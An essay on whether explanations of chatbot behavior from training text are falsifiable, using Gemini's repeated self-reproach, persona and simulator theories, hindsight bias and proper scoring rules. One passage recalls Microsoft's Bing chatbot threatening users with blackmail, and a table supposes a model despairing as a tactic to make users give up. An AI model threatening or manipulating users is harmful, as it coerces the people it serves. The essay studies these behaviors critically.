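# Falsifiability and hindsight bias in explanations of language model behavior from training text

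## The claim that a model continues its training text

In the summer of 2025, Google's chatbot Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a user's coding bug, then wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times in a row. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* suggested that Gemini may have learned this from its internet training text, which includes posts by struggling programmers who express despair in a similar way.

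A corpus explanation is the claim that a model did something because its training text, given the same context, would probably continue that way. Such explanations are common, and they have a serious basis. A language model first learns to predict human text, so that text is an obvious place to look for the causes of what it writes. But corpus explanations are too easy to produce. The training text covers so much human writing that almost any behavior has some precedent in it, and an observer who already knows the behavior only has to think of one.

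Observers proposed two explanations for Gemini's behavior, one involving programmers and the other robots. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* repeated The Register's theory that Gemini had learned from gloomy fictional robots such as C-3PO. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug* reported that Google's Logan Kilpatrick instead attributed such episodes to an "annoying infinite looping bug". A looping bug would explain why Gemini repeated the sentence 86 times, but not why it repeated that particular sentence.

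### How text prediction becomes a chatbot

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust a neural network until it predicts well the next token in a large collection of web pages, books and other text, called the pretraining corpus. A token is a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines a language model as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), which assigns a probability to every possible next token xᵢ given the context x₁ … xᵢ₋₁. To produce text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context and repeats. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

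A base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further, continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions if the context looks like an exam paper. It can still serve as a rough assistant if the prompt is the start of a suitable script. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) mentions a 2021 script that opened with fourteen sample conversations in which an "Assistant" behaves helpfully, so that a helpful reply became the likely next line.

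Post-training turns a base model into an assistant through further training on examples or rewards. Developers run the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the network to make the replies they prefer more probable. The model's output no longer has to match the frequencies of the original corpus, so the claim that a model "continues its training text" may be true of a base model but false of the chatbot built on it.

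A persona is a character, whether human, fictional or artificial, that a model has learned from text to simulate. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A base model continued the story by having David give her a lukewarm reference. To predict such text well, a model must somehow represent what David wants and what Linda does not know.

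### Simulators, role play and personas

Andreas demonstrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three kinds of author in equal numbers. Some believe a set of propositions A, some believe a different set B, and some believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions, each by a single unlabeled author, and trained a small network to predict them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-believer, 33% with a B-believer and 36% only with an author who believed both. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-articles, it produced A-propositions 89% of the time.

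This corpus explanation had ideal conditions because Andreas had built the corpus, so the expected answer, about a third of each, followed from the design before the network generated any text. Outsiders don't have this knowledge of a commercial chatbot's training text. Andreas accordingly claims only that real models *sometimes* infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and that those representations then influence what the models write.

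A few months earlier, the pseudonymous writer janus had published "Simulators", the essay that gave simulator theory its name. The theory holds that a base model simulates the processes that produced its training text. janus distinguished the simulator, the learned rule for continuing a text, from the simulacra, the characters and things that appear when the rule runs, much as the laws of physics are distinct from the objects that obey them. janus argued that a model trained for prediction can therefore simulate agents with any goals. The theory is persuasive as a description of base models, but it explains almost nothing about why a model gave a particular reply, since a model that could simulate any character might have simulated a different one.

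Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed the idea further in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chatbot as playing a range of possible characters at once, which the conversation gradually narrows. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the chatbot says it has thought of an object but has not settled on one. If the user regenerates its final answer, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all its earlier replies just as well.

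Shanahan and colleagues also discussed the events of February 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users with blackmail and declared its love for them. They pointed out that the love triangle and the rogue AI that attacks humans to protect itself are both familiar tropes, so a "suitably prompted" chatbot will play the rejected lover or the rogue machine. The tropes do exist, but the explanation came after the behavior and depends heavily on the phrase "suitably prompted". There is also a gap between the theory and the case, because Shanahan and colleagues say they focus on the base model, while companies, as they note, fine-tune the chatbots they release.

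Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried to close that gap with the persona selection model, published in February 2026. They don't claim the model is original, and they credit Andreas, janus and Shanahan, among others. Their first central claim is that large language models (LLMs) become "predictive models that are capable of simulating diverse personas" in pretraining. Their second is that post-training then "refines the LLM's model of a certain persona", the Assistant, and that users mainly talk to this Assistant.

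The formal statement of *the persona selection model* treats post-training as something close to Bayesian updating. Pretraining leaves the model with a distribution over hypotheses about the Assistant: it might be helpful, or rude, or manipulative. Each training example, an input x with a desired reply y, then counts as evidence. If h is a hypothesis about the Assistant's character, its new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability that such a character would answer x with y:

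P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

After training on many examples, some characters have most of the probability, but there is still a distribution over characters, and the conversation itself can shift it further. To predict what the chatbot will do, Marks and colleagues recommend asking "What would the Assistant do?", though they do not say that the answer accounts for everything. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *The persona selection model*, expresses confidence that this account captures an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that it is complete or will still hold as post-training grows.

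### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that a chatbot is "just continuing its training text" could mean any of three things.

- The precedent claim: some text like this exists in the pretraining corpus.
- The continuation claim: given this context, text of the kind in the corpus would probably go on like this.
- The persona claim: this is what the persona selected in post-training would do here.

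The continuation claim is the corpus explanation in the strict sense. One document can establish the precedent claim, but the continuation claim is about how often a kind of reply follows a given context. It has to concern a class of replies because any exact paragraph is extremely improbable. If B is the class of replies that express despair and x is the context, the relevant quantity is P(B | x), the summed probability of every reply in B. One can estimate it by sampling many continuations of x from a base model and measuring the share that fall in B, though a base model only approximates its corpus. The persona claim requires a description of the Assistant's character that is not drawn from the behavior it is supposed to explain.

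Gemini's despair shows how the precedent claim can be true while the continuation claim is false. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied similar distress in nine models, including Gemma, Google's family of openly available models. They gave each model a task, often an impossible puzzle, and repeatedly rejected its answers. Another language model scored each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. More than 70% of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's eight-turn conversations scored 5 or higher. The figure was below 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

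The web contains text by people despairing over a problem. To test whether despair is a probable continuation, Soligo and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions in the Gemma, Qwen (Alibaba) and OLMo (Allen Institute) families. They took twenty of Gemma's frustrated replies, had another model paraphrase them to remove Gemma's style, and cut them short. For the numeric puzzles, one of the cuts came twenty tokens in, while the tone was still neutral. Each model then wrote fifty continuations of each opening. From the neutral openings, 2% of the Gemma base model's continuations reached high frustration. Even on text questions where the opening had already turned emotional, the base models' rates were only 5% for Qwen, 8% for Gemma and 14% for OLMo.

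Base models come closest to continuing their training text, yet their continuations of neutral openings usually did not express high frustration. Post-training then widened the differences between model families. From the same openings, the post-trained Gemma reached high frustration in 6% of cases, and the post-trained Qwen and OLMo in none. Further training on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut Gemma's high-frustration responses across the main evaluations from 35% to 0.3%, without changing the pretraining corpus.

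The base models wrote a single continuation, without further rounds of rejection, so we cannot infer from the 2% how they would fare over a full conversation. The result also comes from Gemma and may not hold for Gemini, whose base model outsiders cannot test. Still, it casts doubt on an argument that Marks and colleagues had made a month earlier. Some of Gemini's emotional outbursts seemed to harm its work, and they knew of nothing in the post-training of Anthropic's own Claude that would directly encourage such language. They therefore thought it likely that the model was predicting what a human in the Assistant's position would express. They may still be right, because post-training could have selected an anxious persona without anyone intending it, but that explanation is the persona claim and needs separate evidence.

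A low rate in the base model also doesn't prove that the corpus had no influence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions extracted early in pretraining still strengthened the same traits when researchers applied them to the finished assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to instill a desired persona from the first token of pretraining. When pretraining ended, the model scored 52.1% on a test of the intended values, against 49.3% for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). Most of the gap appeared only after post-training. Training text can apparently affect a model in ways that are barely visible in its raw continuations, which would support the persona claim but not the continuation claim.

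### Judging when the outcome is known

Hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was, occurs in many fields. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original article, describes the classic experiments from 1975. Students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the British campaign against the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814. One group was not told how the event ended. Each of four other groups read the same account plus a final sentence that presented one of four possible outcomes as the true one. All the students then judged how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

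Students who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% probability, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across the events. In every one, students rated an outcome more likely when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The outcome they were told also changed which facts they considered important. Students who believed the British had won rated the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" as much more relevant than did those who believed the Gurkas had won. Someone who reads that Gemini called itself a disgrace, and then remembers despairing programmers, may likewise be letting the outcome determine which facts seem relevant. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, they still overestimated what they would have known, so warning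 people does not reliably prevent the bias.

The size of the effect in this setup is less certain than its fame suggests. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failed ones. The successful one had 890 participants and found a fairly large effect (a standardized difference of 0.60).

Fischhoff also saw that such judgments are hard to correct, because there is no clear way to assign a probability to a war that happened once. With a language model, however, researchers can run the same context a thousand times, count how often a behavior occurs, and compare that frequency with the probability someone stated beforehand.

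That comparison is informative only if the explanation could have turned out to be wrong. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Preregistration guards against hindsight bias by fixing a prediction, its measure and its threshold for success in writing before anyone sees the data. Marks and colleagues say that an assistant behaving in ways extremely different from any human, fictional character or other persona would count against their model, but they add that it is "often difficult to adjudicate" whether a given behavior is evidence for it. The question is which of the three claims (precedent, continuation or persona) are falsifiable, and by what evidence.

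## What would count against the claim

The precedent claim is almost impossible to refute, because only a complete search of the corpus could show that it contains nothing like the behavior. The persona claim can fail, but only if someone describes the persona in advance. The continuation claim is more exposed, since researchers can measure the frequency it is about. With C for the pretraining corpus, it concerns

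P(B | C, x),

where x is again the context and B a class of replies. To explain Gemini's outburst by its corpus, in this strict sense, is to say that P(B | C, x) is high when B contains the replies that express despair and x is a long coding session in which every fix has failed.

People who explain a language model's behavior by its training text seldom say how likely their explanation makes that behavior. The word "probably" suggests a probability above one half, but an explanation could survive with a much lower one if every other explanation made the behavior even less likely.

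### Why a single reply refutes nothing

A network trained on all kinds of human writing gives almost every behavior some probability above zero. This is partly because the network's last step turns its scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which never quite reaches zero. The context also rarely settles who is writing. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, a reply to janus's essay, gives the example of a news story that opens with John McCain tending bar at a seedy nightclub. A few quick samples suggested that an OpenAI model gave about a 90% probability that the story came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, which leaves 10% for other sources. On this view, a prediction is a distribution over all the processes that could have produced the text so far, and some of those possible authors will despair while others make a joke or try again.

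No single reply can contradict a corpus explanation in the way that one black swan contradicts "all swans are white". But Mayo (2025) points out in *Severe Testing* that falsification is nearly always statistical. Failing a test is evidence against a hypothesis if the hypothesis would very probably have passed had it been true. Such tests are easy to run on language models. Suppose an explanation predicts that 30% of replies in context x will express despair, and researchers sample 200 replies and find 20 that do. If the true rate were 30%, the chance of finding so few would be less than one in a billion. The result would refute that explanation, but it would not count against one that predicted no rate.

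Researchers sample a model, not the corpus itself, and the two can diverge. *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* shows how far, using a hypothetical model that gives an invented token a 1% probability at every step and, once the token has appeared, repeats only that token. The flaw barely affects how well the model predicts real text, where the token never occurs, but 99.996% of the 1,000-token documents it generates would contain the token. Real models do something similar when they fall into repetitive loops that human writers almost never produce, and a chatbot that writes the same sentence 86 times may well have fallen into one. A base model's rate is therefore a better estimate of P(B | C, x) for a short continuation of an ordinary context than for a long continuation of a strange one.

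### Losing to a rival

Even if no reply can refute an explanation, a reply can still make it less probable relative to another explanation. The likelihood ratio measures this change. It is the probability of the reply under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between the two explanations after seeing the reply equal the odds before seeing it times this ratio.

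Suppose a chatbot might do any of twenty things after its tenth failed fix, such as apologize, ask for the error log, blame the user or despair. Someone who holds the corpus explanation, but can't say which part of the corpus matters here, spreads the probability evenly and gives each behavior 0.05. Someone with a sharper rival account gives despair 0.5 and divides the other half among the remaining nineteen. If the chatbot despairs, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 / 0.05, or 10 to 1 for the rival. A reader who had thought the corpus explanation four times as probable as the rival should now think the rival two and a half times as probable as the corpus explanation.

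The log score is a scoring rule for grading forecasters over many cases. It is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a perfect score is zero and worse scores are more negative. Here the corpus forecaster scores ln 0.05 = −3.00 and the rival scores ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference between two log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, here ln 10 or about 2.3, and the differences add up over independent cases.

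The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a version for many outcomes. Apart from its sign, it is the sum of the squared errors over all outcomes. In the example, the corpus forecaster gets 0.95 and the rival gets 0.26.

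Both rules are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster expects the best score only by stating an honest probability. This is easy to check for the yes-or-no Brier score. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but states p expects a penalty of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right doesn't depend on p, and the first is smallest when p = q. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. They also warn that two proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Anyone comparing explanations should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

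The log and Brier rules differ most in how they treat certainty. A forecaster who calls something impossible gets a log score of minus infinity if it happens, while the yes-or-no Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Someone who spreads probability evenly over everything the corpus might contain avoids that score but gets −3.00 every time. The rival account makes a sharper forecast and risks a lower score. If the chatbot had asked for the error log instead, the account would have given that outcome a probability of only 0.026, for a log score of −3.64. It beats the even spread on average only if despair occurs more than about 22% of the time.

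### How 0.05 becomes 1

Now suppose the corpus forecaster wrote down no prediction and explains the outburst afterwards by saying that the internet is full of despairing programmers and the model continued their text. Despair was nearly certain if the model was continuing such text, so the forecaster has replaced 0.05 with a probability close to 1 without saying so. The log score rises from −3.00 to about 0, and a ratio of 10 to 1 against the corpus explanation becomes 2 to 1 in its favor.

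The hypothesis has changed from "the model continues its corpus" to "the model continues the part of its corpus in which programmers despair". There were nineteen other versions, one for each of the other behaviors, and no reason beforehand to prefer any of the twenty, so each had a prior probability of 1/20. Multiplying that by the near-certainty of despair under the version that fits gives about 0.05 again.

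Mayo quotes the statistician Barnard on the extreme case. One can always oppose any hypothesis that leaves something to chance with the rival hypothesis that things "just had to turn out the way they actually did". This rival gives the data a probability of 1, so no hypothesis can have a higher likelihood, but it has no probability of its own before the event.

The correction is easy in this toy case because the list has twenty entries, but no such list exists for the web. Someone who has just thought of the despairing programmers can't say how many other kinds of writer would have come to mind if the reply had been different, so they can't work out how much to discount the explanation's good fit. That is a practical reason to ask for the number first, even for someone who thinks the order of theory and evidence doesn't matter in principle.

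### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers disagree about whether a theory gains less support from accommodation, which means fitting it to results that are already known, than from predicting results in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

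Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, recalled describing a child's case in 1919 to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who at once explained it by feelings of inferiority without having seen the child. Popper compared a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it with a man who dies trying to save the child. Adler's theory explains both men by feelings of inferiority, which make the first need to prove that he dares to commit a crime and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue. Einstein's theory of gravitation, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse, and photographs without the shift would have refuted it. Popper concluded that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions, and that a theory is better the more it forbids.

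Corpus explanations are uncomfortably close to Adler's. If Gemini had stayed patient through its tenth failure, someone could have explained that by pointing to all the patient tutors on programming forums. By Popper's standard, a defender of a corpus explanation has to name replies that it predicts will be rare in that context, and accept that the explanation is wrong if they turn out to be common.

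Popper's test is blunt, and later writers tried to specify what makes an accommodation bad. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when nothing guards against overfitting, which means matching a theory so closely to the accidents of one data set that it predicts new data badly. In their example, two scientists have the same data. Penny builds a theory on part of it and predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers on all of it. If they arrive at the same theory, it makes no difference that only Penny made predictions, but if nobody can inspect the theories, Penny's success is some evidence that she did not overfit.

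When one can inspect the theories, their complexity does the work. Hitchcock and Sober rely on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data as

log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. A corpus explainer who picks a new genre for each of thirty incidents (despairing programmers for one, gloomy robots for the next) has in effect used thirty adjustable parameters. Someone who describes one character and applies it to all thirty has used far fewer, and deserves more credit for the same fit, even if every incident was known beforehand. The formula needs plenty of data, so it can't grade a single anecdote. But most corpus explanations are single anecdotes, told too loosely for anyone to count the parameters, and there a successful prediction is worth having as a sign that the explainer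 did not simply pick the genre to match.

By Mayo's standard, a claim passes a severe test when the test would probably have revealed the claim to be false if it were. Looking for a precedent in the training text after seeing the behavior is a very weak test, because the search nearly always succeeds, whatever caused the behavior. Claims built from known data can still be well tested, though. Mayo's example is the average test score of a class. The average is computed from the scores, so it was bound to fit them, but it could hardly fit them if it were false. Similarly, the low rate of despair that Soligo and colleagues measured in Gemma's base model is good evidence about that model, whether or not anyone predicted it.

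Opponents of prediction argue that a hypothesis gains no extra support from being proposed before the data are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason deserves the credit. Worrall (2014), in *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, also denies that the order matters. For Worrall, the support depends on whether the theory needed the data to settle something it left open. For example, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light. Physicists can calculate it from the light and dark bands that sodium light makes behind two slits, but those bands then support the completed theory only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave.

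Gemini's outburst similarly fills in a detail that the theory leaves open. It may be evidence of which character Gemini plays, if Gemini plays characters, but it gives little support to the idea that Gemini plays characters at all. So even the philosophers who care least about whether a theory came before its evidence would find very little support here for the usual after-the-fact explanation.

Many philosophers now hold the middle position that prediction matters as a sign of something else, such as a reliable method or a theory without arbitrary parts. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, accepts that this may be so. He argues, however, that scientists who build a theory around existing data can't have faked the data to suit the theory. A similar point applies to chatbots. A researcher who has predicted despair may keep rewording the prompt until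 the model produces despairing text. A user with no theory who posts a strange transcript gives less cause for that suspicion, but may still have picked the strangest of a hundred conversations.

### Evidence that was already known

Behaviors that are already widely known can still, in principle, support a corpus explanation. Astronomers knew about the slow turning of Mercury's orbit well before Einstein explained it, but Dellsén notes that philosophers often treat it as a prediction of general relativity because Einstein apparently did not use it to construct the theory. By the same reasoning, a corpus explanation written down in 2022 could gain support from a transcript recorded in 2021, provided the transcript played no part in shaping the explanation.

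Bayes' theorem makes this oddly hard to express. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e).

If evidence e is already certain, then P(e) and P(e | h) are both 1, so P(h | e) equals P(h) for any hypothesis h. Known facts could then never support a hypothesis, which is absurd. Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colin Howson proposed solving it by using the probabilities one would assign if one did not know e.

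This is logically sound, but hindsight bias makes it hard for a person to do. Researchers can instead measure how often a base model produces such an outburst, using a model whose training text ends before the real one happened. That measurement replaces a person's reconstruction of what they would have expected. The cutoff date matters because Gemini's self-reproach was in the news, and a newer base model may have learned from the coverage that chatbots call themselves a disgrace.

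### The rival explanations

All of this depends on which rival explanations are considered. Mayo discusses an example in which a single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and so makes "90% of swans are white" infinitely better supported by comparison, even though the true figure might be 30%. Similarly, a corpus explanation gains very little support from fitting the evidence better than the idea that chatbots write at random.

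For most behaviors, an explanation from training text has at least four serious rivals. Post-training may have rewarded the behavior, or something close to it. The model may be pursuing a goal that the behavior serves. The behavior may be a failure caused by a capability limit. Or the instructions may have been ambiguous, and the model followed a reading the user did not intend. For a chatbot that despairs after repeated failures, these explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the experiment changes.

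| Explanation of the despair | Change to the experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Present the same failures as a support-desk log, where human writers stay composed | Despair becomes much rarer, in the base model as well |
| Reward in post-training | Compare versions of the model saved during post-training | Despair starts out rare and grows as training goes on |
| Goal pursuit, such as getting the user to give up | Make clear that the session will continue whatever the reply | Despair fades, because it no longer achieves anything |
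| Capability limit, such as a repetition loop | Start the model off with a neutral sentence repeated several times | It gets stuck on the neutral sentence just as readily |
| Ambiguous instructions, with each rejection read as a demand for an apology | Add "if you can't fix it, say so and stop" | Most of the despair disappears |

None of these results would be decisive alone. For example, a model might calm down on reading the added instruction because calm text tends to follow such instructions in the corpus. But someone who explains the behavior from the corpus can claim that result only if they predicted it, preferably with a number, and show that a base model reacts the same way.

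The strict formula also omits post-training. For a finished chatbot, the observed rate is P(B | C, T, x), where T is the post-training, and the corpus explanation amounts to the claim that T changes little. A commenter on *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame* suggested that a fine-tuned model's numbers are no longer probabilities of text, but something more like "goodness relative to fine-tuning". Gemma's frustration rose after post-training, as one would expect if some reward had encouraged despair, although the rise doesn't identify the reward.

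The persona claim is harder to separate from the reward explanation, since both allow despair to grow during post-training. But if post-training has selected an anxious character, the anxiety should also appear in conversations unrelated to failed tasks, such as a request for advice about a job interview, while merely rewarding contrite replies to complaints should have a narrower effect. Rewards can also change behavior in other situations, so a broad effect would favor the persona claim only modestly. Despair that never appeared outside failed tasks would be stronger evidence against it, provided someone had said beforehand that the character was anxious.

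## How the claim survives results that do not fit

Suppose someone says in advance that Gemini plays an anxious character, and Gemini then gives calm advice about a job interview. They could give up the claim. They could also reply that the request resembled text on a careers website, where writers stay calm, or that post-training had suppressed the anxiety in this kind of conversation. Either reply might be right, but someone who can always find such a reply will never have to give up the claim.

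### Shifting the blame

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a theory rarely implies any observation by itself. It does so only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, which are further claims about the case at hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) illustrates this with Newton's mechanics. The laws of motion and gravitation don't tell an astronomer what will appear in tonight's sky until the astronomer adds the positions, masses and speeds of the planets. If H is the theory, A the assumptions and O the observation they jointly predict, a failed prediction tells us only this:

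(H and A) implies O; O is false; so (H and A) is false.

At least one of H and A has to go, but logic doesn't determine which.

Lakatos, a philosopher of science, thought that scientists are often right to keep H and blame A. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly as the earth circles the sun. Nobody detected the shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published, because earlier instruments were too weak. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, but there was none, and the error was in Newton's theory.

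Lakatos judged repairs by what they led to, since nobody could have told the good repair from the bad one by its logic. He called a series of theories that share a core "progressive" if each new version predicts something that neither its predecessor nor its rivals predicted, and some of those predictions come true. A series is "degenerating" if its repairs only explain failures after they happen, or if its new predictions keep failing.

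*Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for people who use simulator theory, between legitimate refinements and "epicycles", named after the extra circles that astronomers once added to planetary orbits to keep the earth at the center. By its criteria, a refinement makes new testable predictions, reveals something simpler underneath, connects the theory to other theories and widens its scope. It also feels natural and explains why the old version worked as far as it did. An epicycle rationalizes evidence after the fact and makes the theory more complicated, isolated and narrow. It feels arbitrary, and nothing explains why the theory needed it.

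Of these criteria, new predictions matter most, and changes in scope are fairly easy to check. Whether a repair feels natural is a poor guide here, since hindsight makes almost any familiar explanation feel natural.

### Five adjustable assumptions

Corpus explanations and persona claims depend on at least five assumptions that a defender can change after seeing a result.

| Assumption | Excuse it allows | Separate check |
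|---|---|---|
| What kind of document the prompt resembles | "The model treated the question as computer code" | Keep the request and change its format |
| Which persona post-training selected | "The Assistant is a different character from the one we thought" | Describe the character beforehand, from other conversations |
| How far post-training moved the probabilities | "Post-training overrode the corpus here" | Give the base model and the chatbot the same context |
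| Sampling settings, the rules for drawing each token | "The program discarded the rare continuations" | Switch those rules off |
| Capability limits | "The model couldn't do what the character would have done" | Ask in another way, or look for the answer inside the network |

Even if each of the five assumptions could take only two values, the theory would have 2⁵ = 32 versions. If each version independently had a 10% chance of fitting whatever behavior turned up, the chance that at least one would fit would be 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. Real versions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a defender who can pick a version after seeing the result would still have many to choose from.

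Marks and colleagues acknowledge most of this flexibility. They don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent character in every context, that the network always stays in character, or that it simulates the Assistant perfectly. Each disclaimer is reasonable, but each can also be used to account for a result that doesn't fit the claim. Whether that is a fault depends on what the revised explanation then predicts.

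### The boiling point of water

Some of the results that do not fit are simple mistakes. Chatbots that could do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and miscounted the R's in "strawberry". A person with the same mathematical ability would rarely make either mistake, so these results seem to conflict with the idea that a chatbot plays a human-like character.

Marks and colleagues answer with an analogy. A character in a story says that water boils at 50°C. There are three ways to read this:

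1. The author knows the statement is false and wants the character to be wrong.
2. The author wants the character to be right but can't manage it, perhaps because the author also believes that water boils at 50°C.
3. The sentence has some purpose other than portraying the character. For example, the author may be using the digits in the book to send a coded message.

Only the third reading counts against the persona selection model, because only in that reading is the network doing something other than portraying the character. Marks and colleagues think the first or second reading fits most of the strange mistakes. They suggest the second for the strawberry case, where the network itself would lack the information about how many R's there are.

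The argument is valid, but it narrows the theory's scope. If an author's ignorance can explain nearly any mistake, then mistakes can't count against the theory, and we can no longer use the theory to predict which mistakes will occur. Support for the third reading would require signs that the errors serve another purpose, such as a pattern that the character has no reason to produce.

The second reading has the advantage that researchers can check whether the network has the answer. For counting letters, the evidence is mixed. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that several open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, came close to the 33% accuracy of random guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave one fixed answer, typically "1", while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly. These results suggest that the networks lack the answer, but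 the paper's title describes a count that the network encodes early in its processing and suppresses later.

People often blame tokens when a language model miscounts the letters in a word, because the network receives the word in chunks rather than as separate letters. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) shows that this can't be the whole explanation. The number of R's in a word is the sum of the R's in its chunks. If "strawberry" arrives as "str", "aw" and "berry", the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. There are finitely many tokens, so a network could in principle store the count for each one and add them up. "Capability limit" is therefore a useful explanation only when someone specifies which features of a word make errors more likely and which changes would remove them.

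Success on the famous question is weak evidence too. According to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), leading chatbots could answer it by November 2025, but small changes, such as misspelling the word with an extra R, still caused errors. There were also signs that developers had trained recent models on the question itself, so a fair test needs words that have not become famous.

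### Does the author know which number is larger?

The decimal error, in which a model says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, is a harder case for the second reading. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes it to tokenization. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", so it compares the last tokens and picks 9.11 because 11 is larger than 9. On this account, the model does not properly represent how large the numbers are.

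*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) found that a model's mistake in comparing 9.8 and 9.11 can depend entirely on the format of the question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, answered wrongly in all 1,000 trials in the official chat format but made no mistakes in 1,000 trials in another format. Transplanting attention patterns at a single layer also fixed the error every time. These patterns determine how much the network draws on each earlier token. The model could compare the two numbers, so it is misleading to say that it did not know the answer.

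*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a similar gap with numbers in different notations. Models were correct only 50–70% of the time on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, yet linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, could recover the right answer fairly accurately. An author who knows the boiling point but writes 50°C by accident might fall under the second reading, since Marks and colleagues define it broadly enough to include any failure of execution. The probe results largely refute the claim that the network doesn't know the answer. The claim that something went wrong on the way to the output is much harder to refute, but it also predicts much less.

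Version numbers in the training text might also explain this mistake. In software, version 9.11 comes after 9.9, and the web contains a lot of software documentation. A defender could excuse the mistake as a capability limit or count it as a success because the model continued text about version numbers. The version-number explanation is easy to test. If it is right, the error should be much rarer when the question is about 9.11 meters and 9.9 meters, and the same answer should be more common, and correct, when the question is about two releases of a program. If the network only compares the last chunks, the units should make little difference.

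Of these repairs, the claim that the network lacks the answer deserves some credit because it can be tested, even though it failed for Llama's decimals. The looser claim about faulty execution will deserve credit only when its proponents list the conditions under which execution should fail.

### An actor with contradictory directions

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" and let it reason before answering. In its reasoning, the model concluded that the sum was correct, but it began its reply by calling the sum incorrect. It reversed itself in the next line and apologized for the confusion. Ignorance can't explain this mistake, because the model had already reached the right answer.

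They attribute this to a strong tendency to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. They concede that people on the internet rarely flip-flop like this over simple facts, so one may reasonably doubt that the network was trying to simulate a plausible person. Their best guess is that the network believes both that the Assistant answers "No" to such questions, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and that the Assistant is helpful and knowledgeable. The network then fails to combine these conflicting beliefs, much as an actor with contradictory stage directions may fail to make a character believable.

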